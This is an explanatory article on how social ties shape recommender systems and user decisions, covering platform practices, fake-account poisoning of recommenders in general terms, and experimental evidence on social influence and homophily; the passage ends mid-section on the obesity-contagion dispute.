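# Social influence in recommendation: how social ties shape decisions and expose social recommenders to manipulation

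## What a social recommender is and why ties can be a weakness

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a particular person will probably like from a catalogue too large for anyone to look through. A social recommender bases its picks on what each user has rated, bought or watched, and also on ties between users, such as friendships, follows and statements of trust. The ties help most when a service has little other data about a user. They also expose the system to manipulation, because anyone can register under a false name and send friend requests.

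Suppose Ruth, a user of a hypothetical film service, has rated two films and has four friends there. Two ratings reveal very little about her taste, so the service also uses the ratings of her friends, who have each rated dozens of films, and puts a heist thriller they liked at the top of her list. A week later, Ruth accepts a friend request from a stranger who has given top marks to an obscure horror film. The next time she opens the service, that film is first on her list. Neither Ruth nor her four friends have rated anything new in the meantime, so the change comes from the new tie.

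### From two ratings to a prediction

The data behind Ruth's list fit into two tables. The ratings table has a row for each user and a column for each film. The tie table has a row and a column for each user, with a 1 where two users share a tie and a 0 elsewhere. *A Survey of Graph Neural Networks for Social Recommender Systems* (Sharma, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reviews 84 papers on social recommenders built with graph neural networks, which are models that update each user's description using the descriptions of that user's neighbours. The survey distinguishes two tasks for these systems, predicting the missing ratings as accurately as possible and picking the N unrated items that each user will most probably prefer.

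The ratings table is nearly empty. Someone who has rated 50 films in a catalogue of 10,000 has filled 0.5 per cent of their row, and Ruth has filled far less. Many services have only clicks and views, not ratings, and these leave a user's intent unclear, as Choi, Ham and colleagues (2026) point out in *PULSE*. For example, people sometimes watch a film to the end and hate it.

Matrix factorization is a standard way to fill the blanks. It gives every user and every film an embedding, which is a list of numbers. It then takes the dot product of a user's embedding and a film's embedding, which means it multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. It adjusts the embeddings until the dot products come close to the ratings already in the table, and uses the same calculation to predict the missing ones. Newer models compute the embeddings in more elaborate ways, but Choi and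 colleagues still score an item for a user with a dot product, and so does X (formerly Twitter) when it searches for posts from accounts that a reader does not follow.

Ruth's own ratings are not enough to determine her embedding. The small model that X released with its feed code in May 2026 uses embeddings of 256 numbers. Two ratings would give only two equations for 256 unknowns, so countless embeddings would fit them equally well. This is the new-user problem, or "cold start", and data from friends can help a recommender get around it.

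To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that an embedding has only two numbers, roughly a taste for suspense and a taste for gore, and that the service gives a new user the average of their friends' embeddings. (In a real model, training sets the numbers, and nobody labels them.) Ruth's four friends average (1.8, 0.8). Adding the stranger, whose embedding is (0.3, 1.8), lowers the average for suspense to 1.5 and raises the average for gore to 1.0.

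| Ruth's embedding | Heist thriller (2, 0.5) | Horror film (1, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Four friends: (1.8, 0.8) | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Four friends and the stranger: (1.5, 1.0) | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The order flips because the stranger makes up a fifth of the average and the two films were already close. With forty such friends instead of four, the thriller would have stayed ahead, at about 3.9 to 3.8. So the people whom ties help most are also the easiest to sway. No serious system uses a plain average, but new users still depend more on ties. *Automatic Self-supervised Learning for Social Recommendations* (2024) describes them as more dependent on the social network than users in general. Choi and colleagues use ties much more extensively than averaging does. To reduce how much the model has to learn, they replace each user's separately learned embedding with one built from the user's communities in the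 social network and the items that friends have used. The user's own record still enters the calculation, but every user's embedding now depends partly on ties, even if the user has a long history.

Sharma and colleagues give the two usual reasons why a friend's ratings might predict Ruth's. Homophily is the tendency of people who are already alike to form ties. Social influence occurs when one person's behaviour changes another's. Either would make friends' ratings informative, and a model can use the similarity between friends without accounting for its cause.

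The resemblance is often weak, though. *Invariance Matters* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found low agreement between ties and preferences in typical social networks, and other work in which feeding the raw network into a recommender brought small gains or even made it worse. People befriend cousins, colleagues and neighbours without necessarily sharing their taste in films. The paper adds that no dataset labels the misleading ties. This matters for security as well as accuracy, because the table records a tie to a stranger with an agenda as a 1, just as it does a tie to a sister.

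### What platforms do with ties

A platform can use a tie in three ways, and an attacker gains something different from each. The platform can use the tie as an input to the prediction, as in Ruth's case. It can also use the tie to find candidates. No service can run its full model on every item it holds, so it first gathers a manageable pool, and friends' activity can determine which items enter that pool. Finally, the platform can turn the tie into a displayed cue, such as a line of text or an icon showing Ruth which friend liked the film.

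Facebook's main feed uses social ties both to find candidate posts and to predict which ones a user will interact with. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* (updated June 2026), the system gathers posts shared by the user's friends, Pages and groups, and a light model cuts them down to about 500. The signals used at that stage may include how many of the user's friends liked a post. Further models then estimate, among other things, how likely the user is to interact with a post, based partly on friends' engagement with similar content. Facebook also uses ties to suggest groups, and the candidates include groups that the user's friends have joined, according to Meta's *Facebook Suggested Groups AI system* (March 2025).

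Some recommendations on social networks are not social in this sense. Facebook also adds public posts from outside a user's connections to the feed, and the signals in Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* are mostly the user's own: posts shared, topics liked and seconds spent on a video. A false friend would have much less influence there. A service can also use ties without being a social network in the ordinary sense. Steam, Valve's computer game shop, bases the most prominent panel of its front page on the games a customer owns and plays, the top sellers and the games the customer's friends play, according to Steamworks' developer documentation, *Visibility on Steam*. Steam also shows purchases in friends' activity feeds, where they act as a cue.

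A platform can show a social cue without making a prediction. In January 2026, Spotify introduced a feature that shows people what their friends and family are listening to in real time. Spotify says that users have to switch it on, and that only contacts they have already exchanged messages with in the app can see their listening. Those contacts can play the same song with one tap. Meta's *New Instagram Features to Help You Connect* (2025) announced the worldwide launch of Instagram's "Friends" tab, which collects public videos that friends have made, liked, reposted or commented on. Friends' activity therefore both selects the videos and gives people a reason to watch. Instagram also recommends a user's reposts to friends and followers, so a creator's video can reach people who have never followed that creator.

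It is harder to tell how much a friend's like counts on X. X's *Our approach to recommendations* lists posts liked by people in a reader's network as one signal for the "For you" timeline, and mentions labels that tell the reader who in the network follows or has reposted an author. Another X help page also lists as a signal how people in the network interact with a post from outside it. The published code takes candidate posts directly from followed accounts and attaches a "mutual follow" score to posts. Yet according to its documentation, X has removed every hand-made feature, and a large neural network now judges relevance from the reader's own history of likes, replies and shares. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, reports that Gregor Wiedemann and other experts consider the code release not very meaningful because the data behind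 the feed remain unclear.

The "friend bubble" on Facebook Reels, the network's short videos, is the clearest example of all three uses in one product. It shows that a friend has liked or reacted to a video. Meta's *Friend Bubbles Enhancing Social Discovery on Facebook Reels* (2026) describes two models that estimate how close two people are. The first estimates closeness in real life, and Meta trains it on a survey that asks randomly chosen users whether they feel close to a particular connection. Meta runs this model every week over trillions of friendships. The second estimates closeness from what people do when bubbles appear. The system then fetches videos that close friends have interacted with, which might otherwise never reach the ranking stage. The ranking models take the strength of the relationship as an input, and the ranking formula includes the probability that a user will engage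 with a video after seeing a bubble.

Ruth's film service has nothing like Meta's closeness models, which are a real obstacle for an attacker. An accepted friend request would not be enough, since Meta shows a bubble only when the estimated relationship is strong. But the estimate draws on signals including mutual friends and patterns of interaction, which a patient impostor could try to build up.

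Meta also reports that engagement rises with the number of bubbles on a video. This doesn't show that bubbles persuade anyone, because videos that several of a person's friends liked may suit that person better even without the bubbles. Experiments are needed to tell the two explanations apart.

### The attacker

The attacker in this literature usually has no access to the company's computers and instead uses fake accounts, also called Sybils, which one person or group controls while posing as separate people. A fake account can rate items and connect to other accounts. Ratings alone do damage. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard picture of data poisoning, in which an attacker registers several accounts and submits invented ratings or reviews for the recommender to learn from. Connections also help the attacker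 reach particular people's lists, as when the stranger's rating of the horror film mattered to Ruth mainly because of their tie.

An attacker needs a real person to act whether ties are mutual or one-way. Choi and colleagues treat ties as mutual, like Facebook friendships, so the target has to accept the fake account's request. On a service with one-way follows, a fake account can follow anyone without asking, but this usually gains the attacker little. A reader's feed draws on the accounts the reader follows, so the attacker still needs the reader to follow the fake account.

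Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, distinguish attacks by their goals. A targeted attack promotes or demotes chosen items, either for everyone or for a particular group, and they expect it mostly from sellers with a product to promote. An untargeted attack makes recommendations worse overall, so that users lose patience and the operator loses money, and it is likely to come from a competing platform. Researchers measure a targeted attack by the chosen item's rank and an untargeted one by the fall in overall accuracy, and an attack can do well on one measure while barely affecting the other.

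Both goals fit the same mathematical form. Write $D$ for the genuine data, $D_M$ for the attacker's false data and $\Theta$ for everything the model learns, embeddings included. The attacker looks for

$$D_M^* = \arg\max_{D_M} L_{\text{attack}}(D, D_M, \Theta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} L_{\text{rec}}(\Theta; D, D_M).$$

The right-hand part is ordinary training, in which the service finds the $\Theta$ that best fits its data without knowing that some of the data are false. The left-hand part is the attacker's choice of false data, scored by the harm or promotion that results after training. In a social recommender, $D_M$ can contain ties as well as ratings. Because every change to the false data changes the trained model, researchers typically alternate between training the model and revising the data.

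To carry this out exactly, the attacker would have to know $D$ and the model. Researchers call this a white-box attack. It is a useful worst case, but most outsiders face something closer to a black box, where they see only what the service recommends. They can build a substitute model, use it to work out the false data, and hope the data also work on the real one. An outsider who studied X's published code would still lack the data, which is what the experts complained about. Wang and colleagues name two limits besides knowledge: money, because fake accounts and false records cost something, and stealth, because the false data have to pass for genuine long enough to have an effect. A published attack that assumes full knowledge and a free supply of accepted friendships therefore shows that a model is fragile, but not that anyone could do the same to a running service.

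### Two dependencies

Whether Ruth watches the horror film depends on her readiness to follow friends and on the model's reliance on tie data. A displayed cue, such as a friend's name, can sway her even if no model uses the tie. A model that uses the tie can also reorder her list without any friend's name appearing on the screen. These weaknesses are separate, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. For example, a person may ignore a film that a false tie has moved to the top of their list, or may follow a cue on a service whose rankings are sound.

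On services like Reels, they can also influence each other. Meta trains its models on records of how people interact with bubbles. If Ruth's film service did the same, and Ruth watched the horror film because a "friend" had liked it, the service would treat the viewing as evidence of Ruth's taste and use it when choosing what to recommend to the four real friends.

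## How much friends' choices change what people do

A friend's name under the horror film would probably make Ruth a little more likely to click on it. Researchers have measured such effects in experiments on tens of millions of people by randomly choosing who sees a friend's choice, or whose friends make a choice. Taylor and Eckles (2017) point out in *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks* that without such randomization, it is very hard to tell whether friends act alike because they influence each other or because they are similar.

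Some of these experiments change only what users see, for example by randomly showing or hiding the fact that a friend has already liked a page. Others change something for the friend, such as by giving them a free subscription, and then track the people around them. An attacker with a fake account might get a name onto someone's screen, but would struggle to reproduce the in-person conversations in which a real friend shares an enthusiasm.

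### One friend's name on an advertisement

In 2011, Facebook showed adverts in a column on the right of the screen. Many promoted the Facebook pages of businesses, films or musicians, and a line of small grey text beneath the advert showed who else liked the page. Bakshy, Eckles and colleagues (2012), in *Social Influence in Social Advertising*, used that line for an experiment on 5.7 million users. They studied cases where at least one of the user's friends liked the advertised page. For each combination of user and advert, they randomly chose whether the line named one of those friends or gave the total number of people who liked the page. The two versions had the same position and typeface, so a difference in clicks had to come from the friend's name.

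Among users with exactly one such friend, showing the friend's name raised clicks on the advert by 5.2 per cent and likes of the page by 10.3 per cent. Naming one friend had much the same effect on users who had two or three friends to name. The experiment's 137.5 million pairings of users and adverts are not all independent, because one person sees many adverts and many people see the same advert. To allow for this, Bakshy and colleagues randomly re-weighted both users and adverts 500 times and recalculated the effect each time. In the middle 95 per cent of the results, the increase in clicks ranged from 4.0 to 6.5 per cent.

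These figures are all relative. Bakshy and colleagues published click rates only as multiples of the lowest rate, so we can't tell how many extra clicks a name produced. If 500 of every 100,000 views led to a click without the name, a 5.2 per cent increase would add 26 clicks. The comparison may also understate the effect of a name, because the version without one showed how many people liked the page, which is itself a kind of recommendation.

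Huang, Aral and colleagues (2020), in *Social Advertising Effectiveness Across Products*, compared a friend's endorsement with no endorsement. They ran their experiment for 21 days from December 2015 on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service and social network that had only recently begun to put adverts in its news feed. Users could like an advert, and their friends would see the like. Each new advert a user received had an 8 per cent chance of appearing without any likes, the same chance of appearing with at most one, and the same chance of appearing with all the likes that friends had given it. The remaining cases were not part of the experiment.

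About 38 million users took part. The researchers hid real likes but didn't invent any, so they could measure the effect of a like only when a friend had liked the advert. After leaving out the other cases and some faulty data, they had 4.9 million users and 82 adverts for 71 products. Seeing a single like made these users 33.75 per cent more likely to click the first time they saw an advert.

That is more than six times the effect of a friend's name on Facebook clicks. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap largely to what was compared, because going from no endorsement to one is a bigger step than adding to an existing endorsement. They also mention that WeChat's adverts were new, so users may have been unusually curious about what their friends liked, and that an advert without any likes may put people off. If it does, part of the 33.75 per cent reflects people avoiding adverts without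 likes.

The lift falls to 16.4 per cent in a regression that controls for the age, gender and city of both user and friend, among other things. This lower figure applies only to the model's reference group of products, because the model has separate terms for goods that confer status and goods that people have to try before they can judge them. Huang and colleagues had agreed with WeChat to publish only relative effects, but they mention that click rates were well below 10 per cent across the experimental groups. At those rates, a 33.75 per cent lift must have added less than 2.5 percentage points.

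### When more friends agree

In their other Facebook experiment, on 23.4 million users, Bakshy and colleagues varied how many friends' names appeared in "sponsored stories", adverts that look like an ordinary news item reporting that a friend has liked a page. Where two friends had liked the page, naming both instead of one raised clicks by 10.3 per cent and likes by 10.5 per cent. Where three friends had liked it, naming two instead of one raised clicks by 8.0 per cent and likes by 8.9 per cent.

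Some theories hold that certain behaviours spread only once several friends have adopted them. If so, later friends' names should have more effect than earlier ones, but Bakshy and colleagues found no significant difference between the effect of adding a second name and that of adding a third. Their results are averages, so some people may wait for a third friend, but users in general did not. An attacker would therefore not need to give someone several false friends before any of them had an effect.

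This experiment cannot measure the effect of naming the first friend, because a sponsored story always names at least one. Each extra name also makes the advert slightly taller and easier to notice. Users with three friends who liked a page clicked more often than users with one, even when both saw only one name. Without the experiment, that difference would have looked like influence.

Three friends' choices may influence a person with ten friends differently than a person with a hundred. *U-Shaped Conformity in Online Social Networks* (Sun, Zhang and Zhu, 2019) reports an experiment that varied the share of friends said to have made the same choice. It took place on Kaixin001, a Chinese social network with a built-in game in which users decorated a virtual house. After picking one of six wall colours, a user might see a message giving a different colour as the recent favourite among their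 friends, and the percentage who had chosen it. The researchers generated both the colour and the percentage at random. The user could then repaint the walls or leave them alone.

About half of the 13,301 users in the main analysis saw the message. The others were a control group. The researchers also drew a colour and a percentage for them but did not display them. The regression results give the following rates of switching to the drawn colour.

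| Share of friends said to have chosen the colour | Switched after seeing the message | Switched without seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| About 50% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| About 80% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| About 100% | 9.2% | 1.9% |

Conformity therefore falls as the majority grows, then rises again as it nears unanimity. Even at 80 per cent, people who saw the message chose the popular colour more often than people who did not, so the dip in the middle is weaker conformity, not evidence that users avoided what their friends liked.

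Sun and colleagues explain the curve with optimal distinctiveness theory, the psychologist Marilynn Brewer's idea that people want both to belong and to stand out. Suppose Ruth has blue walls. If half her friends have green walls, keeping blue may do little to set her apart, while switching to green at least gives her company. If 80 per cent have green walls, blue puts her in a small, distinctive minority. If everyone else has green walls, she is on her own. The explanation fits the curve, but the researchers recorded colours, not motives. The message also reminded users to show their friends the newly painted house, which the control group's message did not do, so the effect of the friends' choice may depend partly on that reminder.

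The size of the response matters to an attacker as much as its shape. More than nine in ten users ignored the invented statements about their friends, even though repainting a virtual wall took a couple of clicks.

### Paying and voting

Bapna and Umyarov (2014), in *Do Your Online Friends Make You Pay?*, studied the decision to pay for Last.fm, a music service with free and paid versions that made a user's subscription visible to others. They gave premium subscriptions to 1,000 randomly chosen users and picked another 1,000 at random who received nothing. They then compared the two groups' friends, leaving out anyone who had friends in both. Because the recipients were chosen at random, their friends should have been, on average, no richer and no keener on music than the friends of those who received nothing.

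Having a friend who received the gift raised the odds of buying a subscription (the probability of buying divided by the probability of not buying) by more than 60 per cent. In Bapna and Umyarov's regression, having such a friend adds 0.5203 to the logarithm of the odds, which multiplies the odds by $e^{0.5203} \approx 1.68$.

However, only about 3 per cent of Last.fm's active users had a subscription, and about 0.2 per cent took one out in a given month. At such low rates, odds and probabilities are almost the same, so a 60 per cent rise in the odds would raise the monthly probability from 0.20 to 0.32 per cent. Among 1,000 users who each had a friend with a gift, roughly one more would subscribe. This estimate is approximate because the 0.2 per cent is for active users in general, and the control group's rate may have differed.

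The relative effect is also uncertain. The standard error in the regression is 0.2549, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase in the odds of 2 to 177 per cent. An earlier announcement from the researchers' business school, Carlson School of Management's *Do Your Online Friends Make You Pay?* (2013), gave the increase as 50 per cent. The experiment is good evidence that friends influence purchases, but much weaker evidence of how strongly they do. A larger experiment would have narrowed the range, but each gift cost the researchers three dollars, and they had calculated beforehand that 500 gifts would be too few to detect an effect.

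A message sent to a particular friend can have a larger effect than a subscription that the friend might not notice. *Identifying influential and susceptible members of social networks* reports an experiment in which software sent 41,686 notifications on behalf of 7,730 people who had adopted a product. The software picked recipients at random from their friends, so that people couldn't target only the friends most likely to respond. Over 44 days, 976 friends adopted the product, or about 2.3 for every 100 notifications. Some of them might have adopted it anyway, so the effect of a notification was probably smaller.

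Two voting experiments on Facebook are the best evidence that friends can influence what people do offline. On the days of the 2010 and 2012 United States elections, Facebook showed users messages encouraging them to vote, and researchers later matched some of those users to public records of who had voted. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports on both experiments. In the 2010 experiment, which included 61 million users, the researchers estimated that the message led about 60,000 of the people who saw it to vote, and that it led another 280,000 people to vote indirectly, through the influence of their friends.

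The 2010 message combined two elements that Jones and colleagues tested separately in 2012. One was a banner at the top of the news feed, with an election-day reminder, a polling-place link, a button for telling friends "I'm a voter" and a list of up to four friends who had already pressed it. The other was feed items showing that friends had voted. Facebook assigned 96 per cent of users to receive both and 1 per cent neither, and split the rest between the banner alone and the feed items alone.

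Jones and colleagues matched about 15 million users to voting records from 13 states. Turnout was 74.08 per cent among those assigned both the banner and the feed items and 73.91 per cent among those assigned neither, a difference that could have arisen by chance. Adjusting for whether each person had voted in 2010 raised the estimate to 0.24 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.44. The interval is wide for such a large experiment because only about 150,000 matched users were in the group that received neither. Considered separately, the banner added 0.12 points and the feed items 0.10, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

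Jones and colleagues call the effect on the person who received the message the direct effect. It isn't purely the effect of a reminder, because the message named friends. To measure influence between people, they identified each user's close friends by how much of the user's activity, such as commenting and tagging, involved each friend. The average user had about five close friends. For each one assigned to the banner, the user's probability of voting rose by about 0.10 points.

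To check whether chance could explain this, the researchers kept the friendships fixed, randomly shuffled 1,000 times who had been assigned to the banner, and recalculated the effect each time. In 99 per cent of the shuffles, the apparent effect lay between −0.09 and +0.07 points, so an estimate of 0.10 would be rare if the true effect were zero.

If each of five close friends adds 0.10 points, the total is 0.5 points, about twice the direct effect. Scaled up to the whole country, these effects give an estimate that the 2012 message brought out about 90,000 voters directly and 180,000 more through close friends. These totals are imprecise. Across the confidence interval, the direct effect ranges from about 11,000 to 160,000 voters.

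The feed items had almost no effect (0.01 points) on the close friends of the people assigned to them. Unlike the banner, they had no button and no link to a polling place, so Jones and colleagues cannot say which difference mattered. But in 2010, too, influence spread only between close friends, who probably knew each other in person. It is plausible that people who saw the banner talked to those around them or took them along to vote, though the researchers did not observe this. If that is what happened, a stranger behind a fake account would have very little of this kind of influence.

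### Relative and absolute effects

A relative effect depends on how common the behaviour was to begin with, so the largest percentage changes in these experiments often reflect changes in the behaviour of the fewest people.

| Experiment and what changed | Relative effect | Absolute effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bakshy and colleagues, one friend's name in grey text | Clicks +5.2%, likes +10.3% | Not published |
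| Bakshy and colleagues, a second friend's name | Clicks +10.3%, likes +10.5% | Not published |
| Huang and colleagues, one friend's like | Clicks +33.75% | Less than 2.5 points |
| Sun and colleagues, claim about friends' favourite colour | About 3 to 5 times the control rate | +1.4 to +7.3 points |
| Bapna and Umyarov, a friend's free subscription | Odds of buying up by more than 60% | About +0.12 points a month |
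| Jones and colleagues, own election message | Turnout +0.3% | +0.24 points |
| Jones and colleagues, one close friend assigned to the banner | Turnout +0.1% | +0.10 points |

The baseline for the relative turnout figures is the 73.9 per cent of people who voted without either element of the message. From that baseline, no message could have raised turnout by 60 per cent. But in absolute terms, a friend's subscription and a friend's election banner had nearly the same effect, about a tenth of a percentage point.

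An effect of that size is useful to someone who can reach millions of people and does not care which of them respond, but it is of little use for getting one particular person to watch a film.

All these experiments had ended by early 2016, and the services have changed a lot since. Grey text beside an advert is easy to overlook, whereas Meta's friend bubbles appear on the video the user is already watching. The bubbles may have a stronger effect, or a weaker one if people have grown used to them.

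### Which friends, products and users

Close friends have more influence than distant ones on Facebook and on WeChat, as they did in the elections. Bakshy and colleagues defined the strength of a tie as

$$W_{ij} = \frac{C_{ij}}{C_i},$$

where $C_i$ is the number of comments and messages that user $i$ wrote on Facebook in 90 days and $C_{ij}$ is the number of those that went to friend $j$ or appeared on that friend's posts. A friend who received 4.5 per cent of a user's comments and messages was already at the 90th percentile. For such a friend, the relative lift in clicks from displaying the name was 8.3 percentage points greater than for a friend who received none, and the lift in likes was 15.1 points greater. If the name of a near-stranger raised clicks by 3 per cent, for example, the name of the closer friend would raise them by about 11 per cent.

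Huang and colleagues used a simpler measure, whether the user and the friend had been in touch by WeChat message in the previous month. If they had, the friend's like multiplied the odds of a click by a further 1.29 for products that confer status and by 1.16 for other products.

Neither team could randomly assign close friends to users. Users whose close friends like a page may differ from users whose acquaintances like it, and they may respond more to any endorsement. Bakshy and colleagues found that users with close friends who liked a page also clicked more often when no name appeared. The pattern is more credible because it recurred on two services and in two elections, but the exact effect sizes could partly reflect which users have close friends with which interests.

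The effect varied even more by product on WeChat. A friend's like raised clicks on adverts for food by 84 per cent, but for financial services by only 18 per cent, electrical appliances by 17 per cent and mobile games by 12 per cent. Of the 71 products, 39 gained significantly from a like and none lost. The largest gain was 270 per cent, though the highest of 71 estimates is usually partly due to chance. Adverts for television shows, the closest category to Ruth's films, had no detectable gain.

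Huang and colleagues tested two explanations for this variation. The first is that people follow their friends to find out whether a product is any good. A like should then count for more with "experience goods", such as clothes and food, which people have to try, than with "search goods", such as laptops, which they can judge from published information, but they found no significant difference. The second is that people follow their friends to keep up with them. A like should then count for more with products that confer status, such as cars and wine, and they found that it counted for 14.8 per cent more. In the model, a like multiplies the odds of a click by about 1.16 for an ordinary search good and by about 1.34 for one that confers status.

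The evidence for status is moderate. Counting clicks over the whole time an advert was in the feed, rather than only at first sight, narrowed the gap to 11.7 per cent and made it only marginally significant. But the wall colours on Kaixin001 also fit the status explanation, because people switched to green paint even though it has no hidden quality for friends to reveal.

A friend's status matters less than how close the friend is. Huang and colleagues measured status by the number of WeChat friends a person had. A like had 4.7 per cent more influence on clicks for status goods, and 2.6 per cent more for other goods, for each standard deviation by which the friend's status exceeded the viewer's. The advantage was similarly small for friends who had read more articles than the viewer about that type of product.

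The number of friends that the user has may matter more. Bapna and Umyarov found larger relative effects among people with few friends, and one of their prediction models shows how steep the difference could be. For a user with $n$ friends, it multiplies the odds of buying by

$$e^{1.578 - 0.258 \ln n}$$

when one friend receives a free subscription. That is a rise of 87 per cent for a user with 40 friends, about 170 per cent for a user with 10 and about 24 per cent for a user with 200. The term for the number of friends falls just short of conventional significance in this model, so the gradient could be gentler.

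Sun and colleagues found the same tendency on Kaixin001, where halving the number of friends raised the message's effect by about 0.8 percentage points. Recently registered users, men, older people and people from poorer towns were also more likely to conform. The researchers suggest that newcomers and people in a minority on the site feel a stronger need to fit in.

Recommenders also have to rely most on social ties for new users with few friends. If these users are the most inclined to follow friends' choices on other services too, then a fake friend will often be able to influence them most easily, both by reordering their recommendations and by setting an example.

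## Telling influence from similarity

Experiments show that friends influence each other, but a recommender learns mostly from observational data. Suppose Ruth and her friend Omar both watch the heist thriller. Omar may have persuaded Ruth, or they may have become friends because they both like crime stories. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates the problem with two friends who jump off a bridge. One may be copying the other, a shared love of thrills may have brought them together, or the bridge may be falling down. Stopping the first friend would tend to stop the second only if the first influences the second.

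### How a tie creates a correlation

Write $X$ for a taste that the service does not record, $Y$ for whether someone watches the film and $A$ for the tie. If there is no influence at all, the causes run like this:

$$Y_{\text{Omar}} \leftarrow X_{\text{Omar}} \rightarrow A \leftarrow X_{\text{Ruth}} \rightarrow Y_{\text{Ruth}}$$

People with similar tastes are more likely to connect, so one person's taste helps predict a friend's taste, but not that of someone picked at random. Omar's viewing therefore helps predict what Ruth will watch, because his viewing is evidence of his taste, and his taste is evidence of hers. Statisticians call the tie $A$ a collider because the arrows from both people's tastes meet there. Selecting cases by a collider makes its causes correlate, and comparing friends means selecting cases by the tie.

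A small example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose half of 1,000 users are horror fans, and a horror film attracts 80 per cent of the fans and 20 per cent of the others. Each user has one friend, who shares their taste in 80 per cent of cases, and nobody pays attention to what their friend watches.

| Users who watched the film | Friend watched it | Friend did not |
|---|---|---|
| Horror fans | 272 of 340 (80%) | 128 of 160 (80%) |
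| Other users | 32 of 160 (20%) | 68 of 340 (20%) |
| Everyone | 304 of 500 (61%) | 196 of 500 (39%) |

Within each taste group, people are equally likely to watch whether or not a friend has watched. An analyst who has no record of taste sees only the bottom row, where a friend's viewing seems to raise the chance of watching by 22 percentage points.

Shalizi and Thomas then add an arrow for influence, from Omar's earlier viewing to Ruth's later viewing. They prove that data on ties and behaviour cannot determine the strength of this influence without further assumptions, because the path through taste can produce the same correlations. Adjusting for what Ruth watched before does not solve this problem, and neither does assuming that every relationship between variables is linear. The analyst has to measure either everything about taste that affects viewing or everything about taste that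 affects who connects with whom.

Influence can also be mistaken for similarity. In another of their simulations, people start with random choices and then copy their friends. Because friends tend to share a trait, the trait comes to predict the choice, even though it has no effect on what people choose. A recommender could likewise mistake a fashion that spread among friends for their individual tastes.

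### Measuring the hidden taste

One remedy is to compare people who resemble each other in every recorded respect except what their friends did. *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks* (Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan, 2009) applied this to Yahoo! Go, a mobile service launched in July 2007. The study used records of 27.4 million people on Yahoo's instant messenger, including whom they wrote to, which phones they used and what kinds of pages they read. The raw data looked like contagion, because the share of adopters among a user's contacts was five times as high for adopters as for other users, and friends tended to adopt within two days of each other.

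The researchers used 46 characteristics to estimate each user's probability of having a friend who had adopted the service. They paired each user who had such a friend with a user who had none but had almost the same estimated probability, then compared how many in each group adopted. When they picked the comparison users at random, people with an adopter friend were nine times as likely to adopt in the first two-week comparison. With matched users, they were about three times as likely. For people with four or more adopter friends, the random comparison gave an estimate seven times the matched one. The researchers describe this as an overestimate of 700 per cent, though strictly it is 600 per cent.

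Over the whole period, Aral and colleagues attributed just over half of adoption among people with adopter friends to homophily. The other 49.8 per cent is an upper bound on influence, because friends may also share tastes missing from Yahoo's records or have seen the same advertising. In the random comparison, each further adopter friend seemed to have a larger effect than the last, because people with many adopter friends resembled those friends more closely. After matching, each had the same or a smaller effect, which agrees better with the Facebook experiment on friends' names.

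Unlike Aral and colleagues, Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, could check their answer against an experiment. Facebook had randomly withheld some news feed items in which a friend shared a link, and people who saw such an item were 6.8 times as likely to share the link as people from whom Facebook withheld it. Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the randomised control group with ordinary users who had not seen the item and tried to recover the same figure.

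The unadjusted estimate was 28.5, which is 320 per cent too high. Adjusting for age and gender still left it 231 per cent too high. Adding one more variable, how often the user had shared links from the same website in the previous six months, reduced the error to 31 per cent. A model with 3,719 variables, most of them counts of past sharing from other websites, gave 7.4, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

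Past behaviour can be a very good proxy for taste when there is plenty of data on it. Easley, Patacchini and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks*, also used machine learning to infer preferences from people's earlier choices. Matching on those preferences lowered the estimate of influence more than matching on the earlier choices themselves or on other observable characteristics. But Eckles and Bakshy warn against expecting the same success with rare or new behaviour. Yahoo! Go was new when Aral and colleagues studied it, so its true share of influence may be well below 49.8 per cent. Ruth is also a hard case because she has only two ratings.

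### The same friends before and after

Another approach compares friends with people who will later become friends. *Socially Nudged* (Wang, Zhang and Hann, 2018) used a large Chinese website where people rate books, films and music. In February 2008 the site introduced friendships, which made each friend's ratings conspicuous to the other. Shared taste probably explains why two people agreed about books before they became friends, but influence may explain any increase in agreement afterwards.

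The main analysis covers 171,588 ratings of 20,480 books. Let $F$ be the average rating that a user's friends had already given a book, and let $T$ be 1 if the friendships existed when the user rated it and 0 if they came later. Apart from the control variables, the fitted model contains

$$\text{rating} = \dots + 0.0259\,F + 0.0494\,(F \times T),$$

with the ratings in logarithms. The link between friends' ratings is thus 0.0259 before friendship and 0.0753 after it, almost three times as strong. In stars, the change is tiny. If the friends gave a book five stars instead of four, the model would raise a four-star rating by about 0.02 stars before friendship and 0.07 after.

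This design works only if the timing of friendships is unrelated to how alike the friends are. If people befriended their closest matches first, more of the ratings after friendship would come from very similar pairs, which would look like influence. Wang and colleagues found no sign that pairs who became friends earlier were more alike than those who did so later. The increase also appeared when the researchers followed the same pairs over time, and the introduction of the site's friend feature alone did not explain it. These checks make influence the best explanation, but they cannot rule out a common cause that arose around the time two people connected, such as joining the same book club.

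The effect was stronger when the two ratings came within ten days of each other. Since a book takes time to read, Wang and colleagues infer that people mostly looked at friends' ratings after reading and then adjusted their own. If so, some of the agreement between friends' ratings is politeness, and a recommender that treats it as shared taste will overestimate how similar their tastes are.

### The dispute over obesity

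The best-known argument about influence and similarity concerns body weight. In *Social Contagion Theory*, Christakis and Fowler (2011) describe how they reconstructed the ties among 12,067 people from the paper files of the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running health study in Massachusetts. Its staff had asked participants to name a close friend who would know where to find them. In 2007, they reported that a person's chance of becoming obese rose by 57 per cent if a friend that person had named became obese. They took this as evidence that obesity spreads between friends.

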